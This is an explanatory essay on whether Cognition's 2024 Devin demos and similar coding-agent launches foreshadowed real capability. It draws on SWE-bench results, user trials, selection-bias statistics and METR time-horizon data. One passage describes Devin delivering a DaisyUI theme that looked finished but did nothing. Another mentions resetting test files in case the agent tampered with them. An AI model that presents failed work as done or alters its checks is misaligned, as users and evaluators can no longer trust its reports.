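# Did the Overstated AI Agent Demos of 2024 Foreshadow Real Capability or Mislead Forecasters?

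## What was claimed for AI agents in 2024, and what was overstated?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a code editor and a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after writing an answer, an agent writes a command, a computer runs it, and the output goes back into the model, which then writes the next command. This continues until the task is finished or the time or money runs out. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent by this loop of action and feedback. Ordinary software, which developers call the scaffold, supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the growing power of agents partly to better ways of combining models with tools.

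In 2024 several start-ups launched agents that were supposed to do the work of programmers. The start-ups relied heavily on demonstrations, which are runs selected to show what a system can do. The best-known agent was Devin, which Cognition launched on 12 March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Within weeks, outsiders showed that part of the launch was overstated. Yet by 2025 and 2026 coding agents did much of what the launch had claimed. The demonstrations may have been early previews of a real capability, or they may have been uninformative and the people who believed them got lucky. The answer affects how much forecasters and risk assessors should change their estimates when a company releases another impressive video.

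Gergely Orosz (2024) noted in *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* that Devin's rival Magic.dev had raised $100 million to build a "superhuman software engineer" without showing a product or a demo. Later in the year, the London start-up Cosine announced a coding agent, Genie, with a record benchmark score. *Agentic Coding Strides Forward* reported that Genie had a waitlist but no release date. Devin is the best-documented case, because Cognition made several distinct claims about it at once and people later checked some of them.

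### What Cognition announced

In its announcement on X, Cognition (2024) claimed that Devin had set a new record on the programming benchmark SWE-bench, passed "practical engineering interviews" at leading AI companies, and completed real jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers.

The longer launch post, Wu (2024), *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, included several clips. In one, Devin reads a blog post and follows it to run an image-generating model. In others, it builds and deploys a small interactive website, sets up training for a language model from a link to a research repository, and fixes a bug with logarithms in sympy, a widely used algebra package. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, wrote that Devin could do engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions".

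Almost nobody could check these claims at the time, since access was by waitlist. The interview claim still can't be checked, because Cognition named no interviewer and described no questions in the announcement, and Wu's post doesn't mention the interviews. There is more evidence for checking the other two claims.

### The benchmark score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* test from work that human programmers had already done. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub. They selected those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that also changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 issues.

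The system receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce an edit. Software then applies the edit and runs the project's tests, which the system has not seen, and counts the issue as resolved only if all of them pass. The codebases average 438,000 lines and the human fixes average about 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is finding where to make the change.

When Jimenez and colleagues first ran the benchmark, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 2, which resolved 1.96% of issues when a search tool picked the files for it to read. When given exactly the files that needed editing, it resolved 4.8%. In both setups, the model read the text it was given and wrote a patch in one attempt, without running any code.

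Three days after the launch, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) described how Devin's score was measured. The company tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 issues, and Devin resolved 79 of them, or 13.86%. Each run lasted at most 45 minutes. Devin started with the issue description and a copy of the code, with the later history removed so that it couldn't look up the real fix. Cognition reset the test files after each run in case Devin had tampered with them. It published Devin's edits and the scoring code, and described failures as well as successes. In one failure, on an issue from sympy, Devin edited the wrong class and changed one comparison operator where four needed changing.

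This is decent reporting from a company with a product to sell. The company also acknowledges here, as it did not in the launch post, that neither of the earlier figures is strictly comparable with Devin's, because neither came from an agent. That difference matters a lot. Two months later, Yang and colleagues at Princeton published an open agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model resolved 1.31% of SWE-bench with the old read-and-patch method and 12.47% inside their scaffold, a nearly tenfold gain from letting it look around, run things and try again.

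The jump from 1.96% to 13.86% was real, but it probably reflected the switch to agents more than anything specific to Devin. An academic team roughly matched Devin's score in the open, with 12.47%, so people no longer had to rely on Cognition's word that an agent could score that high. The two scores are too close to rank, because chance alone could shift a score on 570 sampled issues by nearly three percentage points either way.

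A concern about both teams' results is that the models had very likely seen code from these popular projects in training. Such exposure is called contamination when it includes the benchmark's own tasks or answers. Cognition acknowledged the exposure and pointed out that the models it was comparing against shared it.

### The Upwork video

The Upwork claim rested on one clip. A client wanted to run the computer-vision models in a repository on a rented Amazon server, and asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it". According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence of the request, about running the models, and told it to figure out the rest, so Devin never saw the request for instructions. It wrote and debugged some code, ran the model and compiled a report on a sample of the output, none of which the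 client had asked for.

In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a video critiquing the clip. His most damaging finding was that Devin had created the file it was shown debugging, and was repairing its own mistakes. Viewers would naturally assume that the file belonged to the client's repository. Brown (2025) recalled in the *Internet of Bugs Newsletter* that this surprised him, because he had thought it perfectly reasonable that a language model should be able to debug real code.

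ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations* reports that Brown did what the client had asked for in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on the job and failed. Devin's slowness is the weakest of the complaints, because an agent that needs six unattended hours for a half-hour job could still be worth having if it is cheap and gets the job done.

80 Level reported that another critic, the machine learning engineer Devansh, spotted the words "road damage" in the search box on screen. This suggests that someone at Cognition had searched for a job that would suit Devin. Choosing a suitable job is normal for a promotional video, but it is a reason not to treat the clip as representative of Upwork jobs.

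Brown's verdict was more measured than the word "lie" in his video's title suggests. Tangermann, in *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, quotes him calling what Devin did "kind of impressive". Brown thought the lie was the company's statement that viewers would see Devin "get paid for doing work". The launch post supports his criticism. Wu's caption accurately describes Devin writing and debugging code to run a vision model, then compiling a report, but the clip doesn't support the introductory claim that Devin could do real Upwork jobs.

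### A month of ordinary tasks

At launch, only people to whom Cognition had given access could describe Devin from experience. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, said the examples weren't just cherry-picked, according to LeadDev's *What is Devin and can it really replace developers?* (2024). Wu's launch post thanks Collison for his support, so he was hardly neutral. Andrew Kean Gao, a student with early access, had more mixed results, according to The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming*. Devin built him a working browser extension, got a good way into a chess game before hanging, and made an unsatisfactory chart of Antarctic temperatures.

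Cognition opened Devin to paying customers in December 2024, at $500 a month. The most useful outside evidence of its performance came a few weeks later from Answer.AI, a small research lab. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) gave Devin 20 tasks from their own work over a month, and reported 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*.

One of the tasks Devin completed was pulling data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both services, walked the user through the menus for setting up credentials, and delivered a correct spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of the user's time. One of the tasks it failed, writing a program to fetch an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar, sounds no harder, but Devin got stuck trying to parse the web pages and never recovered.

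The team was bothered more by being unable to predict which tasks Devin would fail than by its low success rate. Tasks that resembled the early successes failed, sometimes after days. On one feature, a team member spent several hours helping Devin through its attempts, gave up, and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes. Users who can't tell in advance which tasks will work will repeatedly lose time this way.

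In their appendix, all three successes came from the 11 tasks that involved building something new or doing research, and none from the 9 that involved existing code. This is thin evidence of a pattern, because three successes placed at random among 20 tasks would all miss those nine about one time in seven. With only 20 tasks, the results also fit a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The tasks were the team's own, and several were built on nbdev, a niche tool that Devin handled badly, so another team might have had better results.

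In *Hands-on Experience with Devin* (2025), a Stanford researcher who builds agents reported similar failures from another one-month subscription, and remarked that users' experience lagged far behind fast-rising benchmark scores. The researcher also called Devin "a solid step" towards useful agents, and said it was the only outside agent they had managed to use across multiple sessions.

Three in twenty is 15%, which is close to 13.86%. The match is probably luck, because the tasks had little in common and the two figures are separated by most of a year of product development. Still, a buyer who had ignored the clips and expected Devin to fail six times out of seven would have been about right.

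### Capability, reliability and three ways to overstate

Capability is what a system can do at least sometimes, under good conditions. Reliability is how often it succeeds on tasks that nobody picked to suit it. A demonstration can establish capability with a single run, but assessing reliability takes many runs, with the failures counted.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability more finely, and one of their measures shows why an average score can leave out so much. They run an agent several times on each task, take $p$, the share of runs in which it solves that task, and average $(2p - 1)^2$ across tasks. This measure is highest when the agent either always solves a given task or never does.

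An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and never the rest scores 1 for consistency, while one that solves every task on half of its attempts scores 0. Both average 50%, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first agent and can't predict whether the second will succeed on any given task. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Yang and colleagues had found similar inconsistency in 2024, when their agent's average score barely moved over six runs but the set of issues it solved changed considerably.

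From the first week, people treated demos as evidence of reliability, which no demo could show. The chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity said Devin's demo was the first of any agent that "works reliably" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Devin*, 2024).

With this distinction in hand, the launch claims come apart into three kinds of overstatement.

At its March 2024 launch, Cognition falsely described part of what it had shown. It presented the Upwork clip as a completed, paid job, but the clip shows an agent doing some programming loosely related to a job advertisement. Later progress in AI agents does not make that description accurate.

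Most of the other clips probably showed real but unrepresentative successes. Nobody has shown that Devin didn't build the website or fix the logarithm bug. But the post shows a sympy bug that Devin fixed, and only the technical report shows one that it didn't. Someone who watched only the reel couldn't have known that Devin failed about six times as often as it succeeded on the benchmark.

The phrase "AI software engineer" overstated Devin's abilities in a different way, by describing a true result as a whole job. Devin did resolve 79 SWE-bench issues, but each started from a problem that someone else had written down and ended with tests that someone else had written. An engineer's job includes working out what the client wants, and in the Upwork case people at Cognition did that part for Devin and got it wrong. The interview claim, if true, has a similar problem. Employers use interviews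 to predict how a human candidate will handle work the interview doesn't cover, and nobody had established that interviews can predict this for an agent.

The benchmark score is a different kind of claim from those in the videos. Academics with no stake in Devin had picked the tasks, Cognition sampled from them at random, and the score counts the 491 failures. Anyone could inspect the edits. The test was not fully independent, since Cognition ran it and chose whether to publish the result. But Devin could have done badly, and everyone could have seen by how much, whereas a company can discard a promotional clip that goes badly.

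### Two readings

On the preview reading, the demonstrations made a real capability look better than it was. The clips showed a language model using a shell, an editor and a browser in a loop, reading its error messages and trying again, and the coding agents that later worked have the same design. Devin's problem was mainly that it succeeded too rarely. It could read unfamiliar documentation, set up an environment and deliver a working result at least some of the time, as Answer.AI's early wins confirm, and engineers are often good at making something reliable once it works at all. The benchmark score was genuine, and the results from Princeton's open agent soon showed that it was no fluke. Mowshowitz assumed from the start that the demos were "supremely cherry-picked" and still concluded that Devin was a big step up, with more to come. On this view, Brown was right about the video, but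 it was a mistake to treat his debunking as a forecast about agents.

One argument for treating the demos as noise is that a start-up that needs attention will publish its best run whether dependable agents are one year away or ten, so the run can't help a forecaster tell which is true. Orosz argued that newcomers also had a commercial reason to exaggerate, because Microsoft's GitHub Copilot already dominated the market for coding assistants and they had to promise to replace engineers to get noticed. A forecaster in March 2024 needed to know how often Devin succeeded, on whose tasks and with how much help. The technical report gave some of this information, but the videos gave none, and the one checkable claim about paid work that Cognition made in a video was false. People who expected capable agents by 2026 turned out to be right, but the videos were not good evidence for that forecast.

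Worse, on this reading, the clips led people to misread the good evidence presented alongside them. Mowshowitz, a careful reader who was arguing for caution at the time, wrote that Devin could do 13.8% of Upwork projects. He had applied Devin's benchmark score to the Upwork work shown in the video, but nobody had measured what share of Upwork projects Devin could do.

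## What can a hand-picked success tell us?

Suppose a company gives its agent 20 tasks, records every run and publishes one that worked. Say the agent succeeds on a share $p$ of tasks like these, and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting at least one success in $n$ attempts is then

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that every attempt fails.

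An agent that succeeds 15% of the time, close to Devin's score on SWE-bench, has a 96% chance of producing at least one success the company can show if it gets 20 attempts. The chance is almost 100% for an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, and 2% for one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts and so, for practical purposes, can't do the work.

Dividing one of these chances by another gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The published success is about 48 times more probable from the 15% agent than from the one that practically can't do the work. Someone who thought those two equally likely beforehand should now put the odds at 48 to 1 in favor of the 15% agent. But the same video is only 1.04 times more probable from a 75% agent than from a 15% agent, so it barely helps buyers tell an agent they could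 delegate work to from one whose mistakes they would constantly have to fix.

These inputs and all the rates and probabilities assumed below are illustrative. The number of attempts matters a great deal, but vendors seldom publish it.

| Attempts behind one published success | 15% agent against 0.1% agent | 75% agent against 15% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 5 | 111 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
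| 20 | 48 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 200 | 5.5 to 1 | 1.00 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.00 to 1 |

A single attempt is a decent test of reliability if the company has promised to show it whatever happens. After a thousand private attempts, even an agent that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing a usable clip. Picking a task that suits the agent has a similar effect, because the agent is more likely to succeed at it than at the work viewers have in mind.

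### Presence and absence

Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer on AI, wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." The remark was about GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year. When GPT-3 seemed to fail at something, Gwern found that changing the prompt or settings nearly always got it to succeed.

Likewise, one genuine success refutes the claim that no agent can do a given task, but a failure doesn't prove that claim, because better instructions or a better scaffold might have worked, as the Princeton team's scaffold did on SWE-bench.

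Repeated failures do put an upper limit on an agent's likely success rate under the test's conditions, though. An agent with a 15% success rate would have only about a 4% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so 20 straight failures would be good evidence that the agent's success rate is below 15% when it is used that way on those tasks.

An existence proof is also narrow. A video of an agent fixing one bug in sympy proves only that it can fix that bug. Viewers assume it can fix similar bugs because, in their experience, a programmer who can fix one can usually fix the next. A single video can't show whether an agent's skills generalise in the same way.

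### When outsiders choose the tasks

Answer.AI's month with Devin produced 3 successes in 20 tasks that the vendor hadn't chosen. If each task were an independent draw, and the three inconclusive results counted as failures, the likelihood ratio for a 15% agent against a 75% agent would be

$$\frac{0.15^3 \times 0.85^{17}}{0.75^3 \times 0.25^{17}} \approx 8.7 \text{ million}$$

or roughly nine million to one. Leaving out the inconclusive tasks brings it down to about 220,000 to one. The hand-picked video managed 1.04 to 1 on the same question.

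The nine million figure isn't credible. The tasks came from one small team, and Hamel Husain's *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* reports that Devin struggled with the team's internal tools despite extensive documentation. A weakness like that can cause several tasks to fail, so the later failures add little evidence beyond the first.

The standard statistical correction for this treats $n$ tasks as carrying about as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two tasks. With a modest correlation of 0.16, 20 tasks count as about five. The likelihood ratio shrinks to roughly its fourth root, a little over 50 to 1. That is still a strong reason to prefer 15% to 75%, at least for work like Answer.AI's.

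*Testing Devin* (2024) describes a trial at Liquid AI, which subscribed on the day Devin went on general sale. The tester gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application, from improving its deployment to adjusting its interface, and spent $212 on credits. Devin fully succeeded at one task, the simplest, and partly succeeded at another. These ten tasks are better evidence of how Devin handles other people's work than ten more from Answer.AI would be, because the code, the tools and the person writing the instructions are all different.

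Outsiders can be selective too, since a customer disappointed by a much-hyped product is probably more likely to write about it than one who finds it mildly useful. Both trials at least report every task they counted, so readers know the denominator.

### When the video only looks like a success

The discussion so far has assumed that the published success is real. But the Upwork clip presented a job as done when Devin hadn't done what the client asked, and even an honest viewer can mistake an agent's failure for a success.

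Answer.AI came across a misleading result that nobody had staged. The team asked Devin to make a minimal theme (a set of colours and styles) for DaisyUI, a library of ready-made web page components. Devin returned a link to a page that looked good. When a team member tried to modify the theme, they found that it had no effect and that the colours on the page were DaisyUI's defaults. A recording that stopped at the finished page would have looked like a success.

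Suppose a company with no real success to show still has a 50% chance of producing a convincing video. With 20 attempts, the 15% agent now yields a convincing video about 98% of the time, and the agent that practically can't do the work yields one about 51% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 48:1 to about 2:1.

Suppose a sceptic initially gives a 10% probability to the 15% agent and 90% to the hopeless one. If every published success is real, the video should raise that 10% to 84%. If 5% of the companies with nothing to show can still produce a convincing video, the likelihood ratio falls to 14 to 1 and the final probability to 61%. If half of them can, the final probability is only 18%.

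Fifty percent may not be too high. At least one of Answer.AI's 17 tasks without a clear success looked fine on the surface. If one in 17 were the usual rate, a company that failed at 20 tasks would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one failure that looked like a success. One case is weak evidence for a rate, and a careful company would check its runs and discard these false successes. Still, someone making a launch video has less reason to test the theme than a customer who has to use it.

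### The rule behind the selection

All of these calculations depend on how the company chose what to show. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the person chose which flips to report.

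If the speaker had picked those three flips before tossing the coin, the report gives three unbiased observations, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker's rule is to report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%. The words and the coin are the same in both cases, so a listener has to consider the speaker's rule for choosing what to report. Likewise, identical footage could be presented as "the run we committed to showing" or "our best run this month".

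The essay centers on a "clever arguer" hired to persuade buyers that a box contains a diamond, who may say only true things but may leave out inconvenient facts. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) argues against ignoring such people entirely. A convincing case for something false is usually hard to build with ordinary resources, so a convincing case is still weak evidence for its claim. In the demo model, that difficulty corresponds to the hopeless agent's 2% chance of producing a success. The argument weakens as convincing fakes get easier to make.

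Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome evidence. People who already know the best arguments for their own side have no reason to think that a one-sided case against them leaves out new ones, so they still have to account for the unwelcome fact. A critic who had claimed in March 2024 that language models couldn't work from unfamiliar documentation was in this position if the clip of Devin doing so was genuine.

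In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky adds that a listener's confidence should rise with each good point the arguer makes, then drop suddenly when the arguer stops, because the listener now knows there are no more. Similar reasoning applies to a product launch. A company with a dependable agent could let anybody try it, but Cognition's reel ended with a waitlist. Viewers then had some reason to lower their estimates, although a shortage of computing capacity would also explain a waitlist.

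### What a sceptic should make of silence

Economists have studied a stronger version of this reasoning, in which the audience's suspicion forces the seller to reveal everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may stay silent but may not lie. Buyers who read "at least six apples" on a label should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best by printing the true number. The argument works even when there is only one seller and the product is new to buyers.

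*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. If buyers can detect that something is missing, they treat the omission as bad news, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

Cognition's benchmark score fits this logic rather well. Reporting that Devin failed on six issues out of seven was better than saying nothing, because the earlier figures were even lower. The same logic suggests reading the company's vaguer claims in their weakest form. "Practical engineering interviews" at leading AI companies could mean two interviews, out of any number attempted. ITPro quotes a claim that Devin could "make money taking on messy Upwork tasks", but no sum is mentioned, so a sceptic should assume it earned nothing.

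The theory doesn't cover the phrase "first AI software engineer" in the title of Wu's launch post. Grossman gives the similar example of a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." No third party can verify that claim, because nobody has said what "best" means.

The assumptions may not hold for AI launches in general. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration might stop the salesman from misreporting. That makes sense when the demonstration settles the question in front of the buyer, but a recorded run on the vendor's own machine can leave the central fact in doubt, as the Upwork clip did.

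AI demo videos fall even further short of the requirement that buyers notice what is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that his main result assumes buyers can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves aside the case where they can't tell how much data the salesman has. Viewers of AI videos are in that position because they don't know how many runs the company discarded.

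Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's results. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. The selection can still be informative if the buyer knows the total number of results. With 20 attempts, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time is about six times as likely to have at least five successes to show as one that succeeds 15% of the time. With 100 attempts, the ratio is almost exactly 1, because both agents would nearly always have five to show. A long reel of successes is therefore impressive only alongside a count of attempts. A public benchmark supplies that count. It also makes it easier to notice when a vendor reports no result, because everyone knows that the test exists and that the vendor could have run it.

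*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews decades of research on why sellers in ordinary markets often don't disclose their quality. It notes that highly ranked hospitals tend to advertise their rankings, while average ones don't. It also lists eight assumptions behind the full-disclosure result, but most of them fit AI launches poorly.

One assumption is that products differ along a single scale of quality. Agents differ in speed, price, reliability and the kinds of task they suit, so a vendor can publish results only for the dimension on which its agent does best. Another is that buyers all want the same thing, but a developer who needs quick prototypes may be happy with an agent that is hopeless at maintaining old code. A third is that buyers know the range of quality on offer. In March 2024, hardly any scores for coding agents had been published, so few people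 could have said what a bad one looked like.

Disclosure also has drawbacks for sellers. Testing costs money, and the results may help competitors. Dranove and Jin describe sellers who keep a good score to themselves because they fear having to publish a worse one later.

The theory also assumes that sellers know their own quality, but a start-up with few customers may have little idea how its agent performs on other people's work. Suppose half of the good vendors and half of the bad ones haven't run a given benchmark, and that among the rest, the good ones publish their results and the bad ones don't. A bad vendor is then twice as likely to stay silent as a good one, which justifies some suspicion of silent vendors but not the assumption that their agents are bad.

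Grossman proposes that sellers guarantee the outcome when buyers can't verify quality directly. A carmaker can't easily prove that its cars are well built, but it can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers can treat a limited warranty as a bad sign. Liquid AI's tester spent $212 in credits to get one complete success, so Devin's customers evidently bore much of the cost of failure. This is weaker evidence against Devin than a limited warranty is against a car, because Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, while an agent may also fail because the customer described the task badly.

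Finally, the theory holds only if the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which one player could reveal private information to another or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their expectations of how receivers would respond were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. Feedback on an AI launch can be slow. Most people who watched Devin's videos in March 2024 couldn't try it on their own tasks until December.

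## Did coding agents come to do what the demos had shown?

Cognition's launch materials claimed that Devin could fix issues in real repositories, build and deploy an application, complete freelance jobs, and work as a software engineer. As of late 2026, coding agents fix issues well and can build far larger software than the small website in Devin's clip. They still fail most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a broad test of freelance work. In November 2026, a research organisation tried to hand its staff's own tasks to six leading models, and none of the models was good enough.

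An agent often manages something once long before anyone can depend on it, so some of these claims have two dates.

### Fixing issues

Outsiders confirmed the basic claim within two months, when the Princeton team's open agent nearly matched Devin's 13.86% on SWE-bench. About six months later, agents were fixing more than half of the issues, although these scores come from a different version of the test.

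In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 of the original 2,294 issues. Software developers had reviewed a larger sample and removed issues with vague descriptions or with hidden tests that might reject a correct fix. In November 2024 the developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, reported 53% on this subset using Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, put the best score at about 64% in April 2025 and about 75% in August. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5.

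Scores rose about sixfold, from 13.86% to 80.9%, partly because the later score is from an easier subset of the benchmark. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the subset, Verified. If Devin's score had risen in the same proportion, it would have been about 29%, so the improvement was closer to threefold. This conversion is rough because it relies on one model.

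A minimum improvement can also be calculated without any conversion. All 500 issues come from the original benchmark, and 80.9% of them is about 405. An agent that fixed those and failed all 1,794 issues outside the 500 would still score 17.6% on the full set, above Devin's 13.86%. No real agent would do that badly on the rest, so the true gain must be much larger.

Vendors ran most of these later tests themselves, and some models may have seen the fixes in training. Passing the tests is also easier than satisfying the people who maintain the code. *Progress Report* (2026), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, lists a finding that maintainers would refuse to merge many of the patches that pass.

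### How long a task can an agent finish?

SWE-bench fixes are mostly short, but Wu had promised tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". The best-known measure of whether agents can sustain long tasks comes from METR. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that it uses task length because agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

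METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task, though for some tasks METR has to rely on expert estimates. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write it is

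$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human needs and $b$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $H$ the chance is exactly 50%, and $H$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are for people. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Those two numbers determine the curve, with $b$ at about 0.8, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. That last figure is a rough extrapolation, because METR doesn't have enough very short tasks to measure 99% reliability. But it shows how much longer a 50% horizon can be than the tasks a user could leave unchecked.

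A model can also be fairly consistent on individual tasks at its 50% horizon, rather than having an even chance of completing each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
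| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so small differences between rows mean little. Claude 3 Opus came out in the same month that Devin launched. METR's David Rein explains the Opus 4.5 figure in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

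The figure for Opus 4.6 is much less certain. METR first estimated it at about 14 and a half hours, then found a mistake in its curve-fitting. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because few tasks in the set were long enough to challenge the model. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40.

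METR added three more models to its results in April and May. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from The Information's account of the update, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

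METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. After METR added longer tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* calculated a tenfold increase per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

### How far to trust the trend

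The speed of the trend is more certain than any one row of the table. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on a few successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time too.

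Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The climb after Devin's launch started in that range, with Claude 3 Opus, so measuring its first part in minutes overstates the improvement.

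Naam (2026) makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have released on how their models do on internal research tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

The size of that gap depends partly on Naam's method. He estimated the METR-style horizons from a separate index of benchmark scores rather than measuring them directly. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no agent could reach 80% success. Even so, a 33-fold gap would be hard to explain by these problems alone, and METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained, have clear instructions,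 and can be scored by a program.

In its November update, METR tested models on some messier work. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

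A likely reason is the way companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best when a computer can do the scoring. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Most of Devin's launch clips showed work that can be checked by running the code.

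### Building an application

Within days of its launch, Devin built a browser extension for Andrew Kean Gao. This was early outside evidence that an agent could make a small working program. Answer.AI's month of using Devin added a few more cases at the start of 2025.

Nobody seems to have timed a person building the interactive website in Devin's clip. If it would take a competent developer an hour or two, METR's figures suggest that the best models could complete comparable work in about half of attempts by the spring or summer of 2025. This is an inference from other tasks, and METR's tasks are a poor guide to deployment, where a program has to work on a real server with real accounts and passwords.

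By 2026 people were using coding agents on projects much larger than small websites. Bun, an open-source program that runs JavaScript, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That is nearly 50,000 lines of the original code a day, whereas the human fixes in SWE-bench average 33 lines each.

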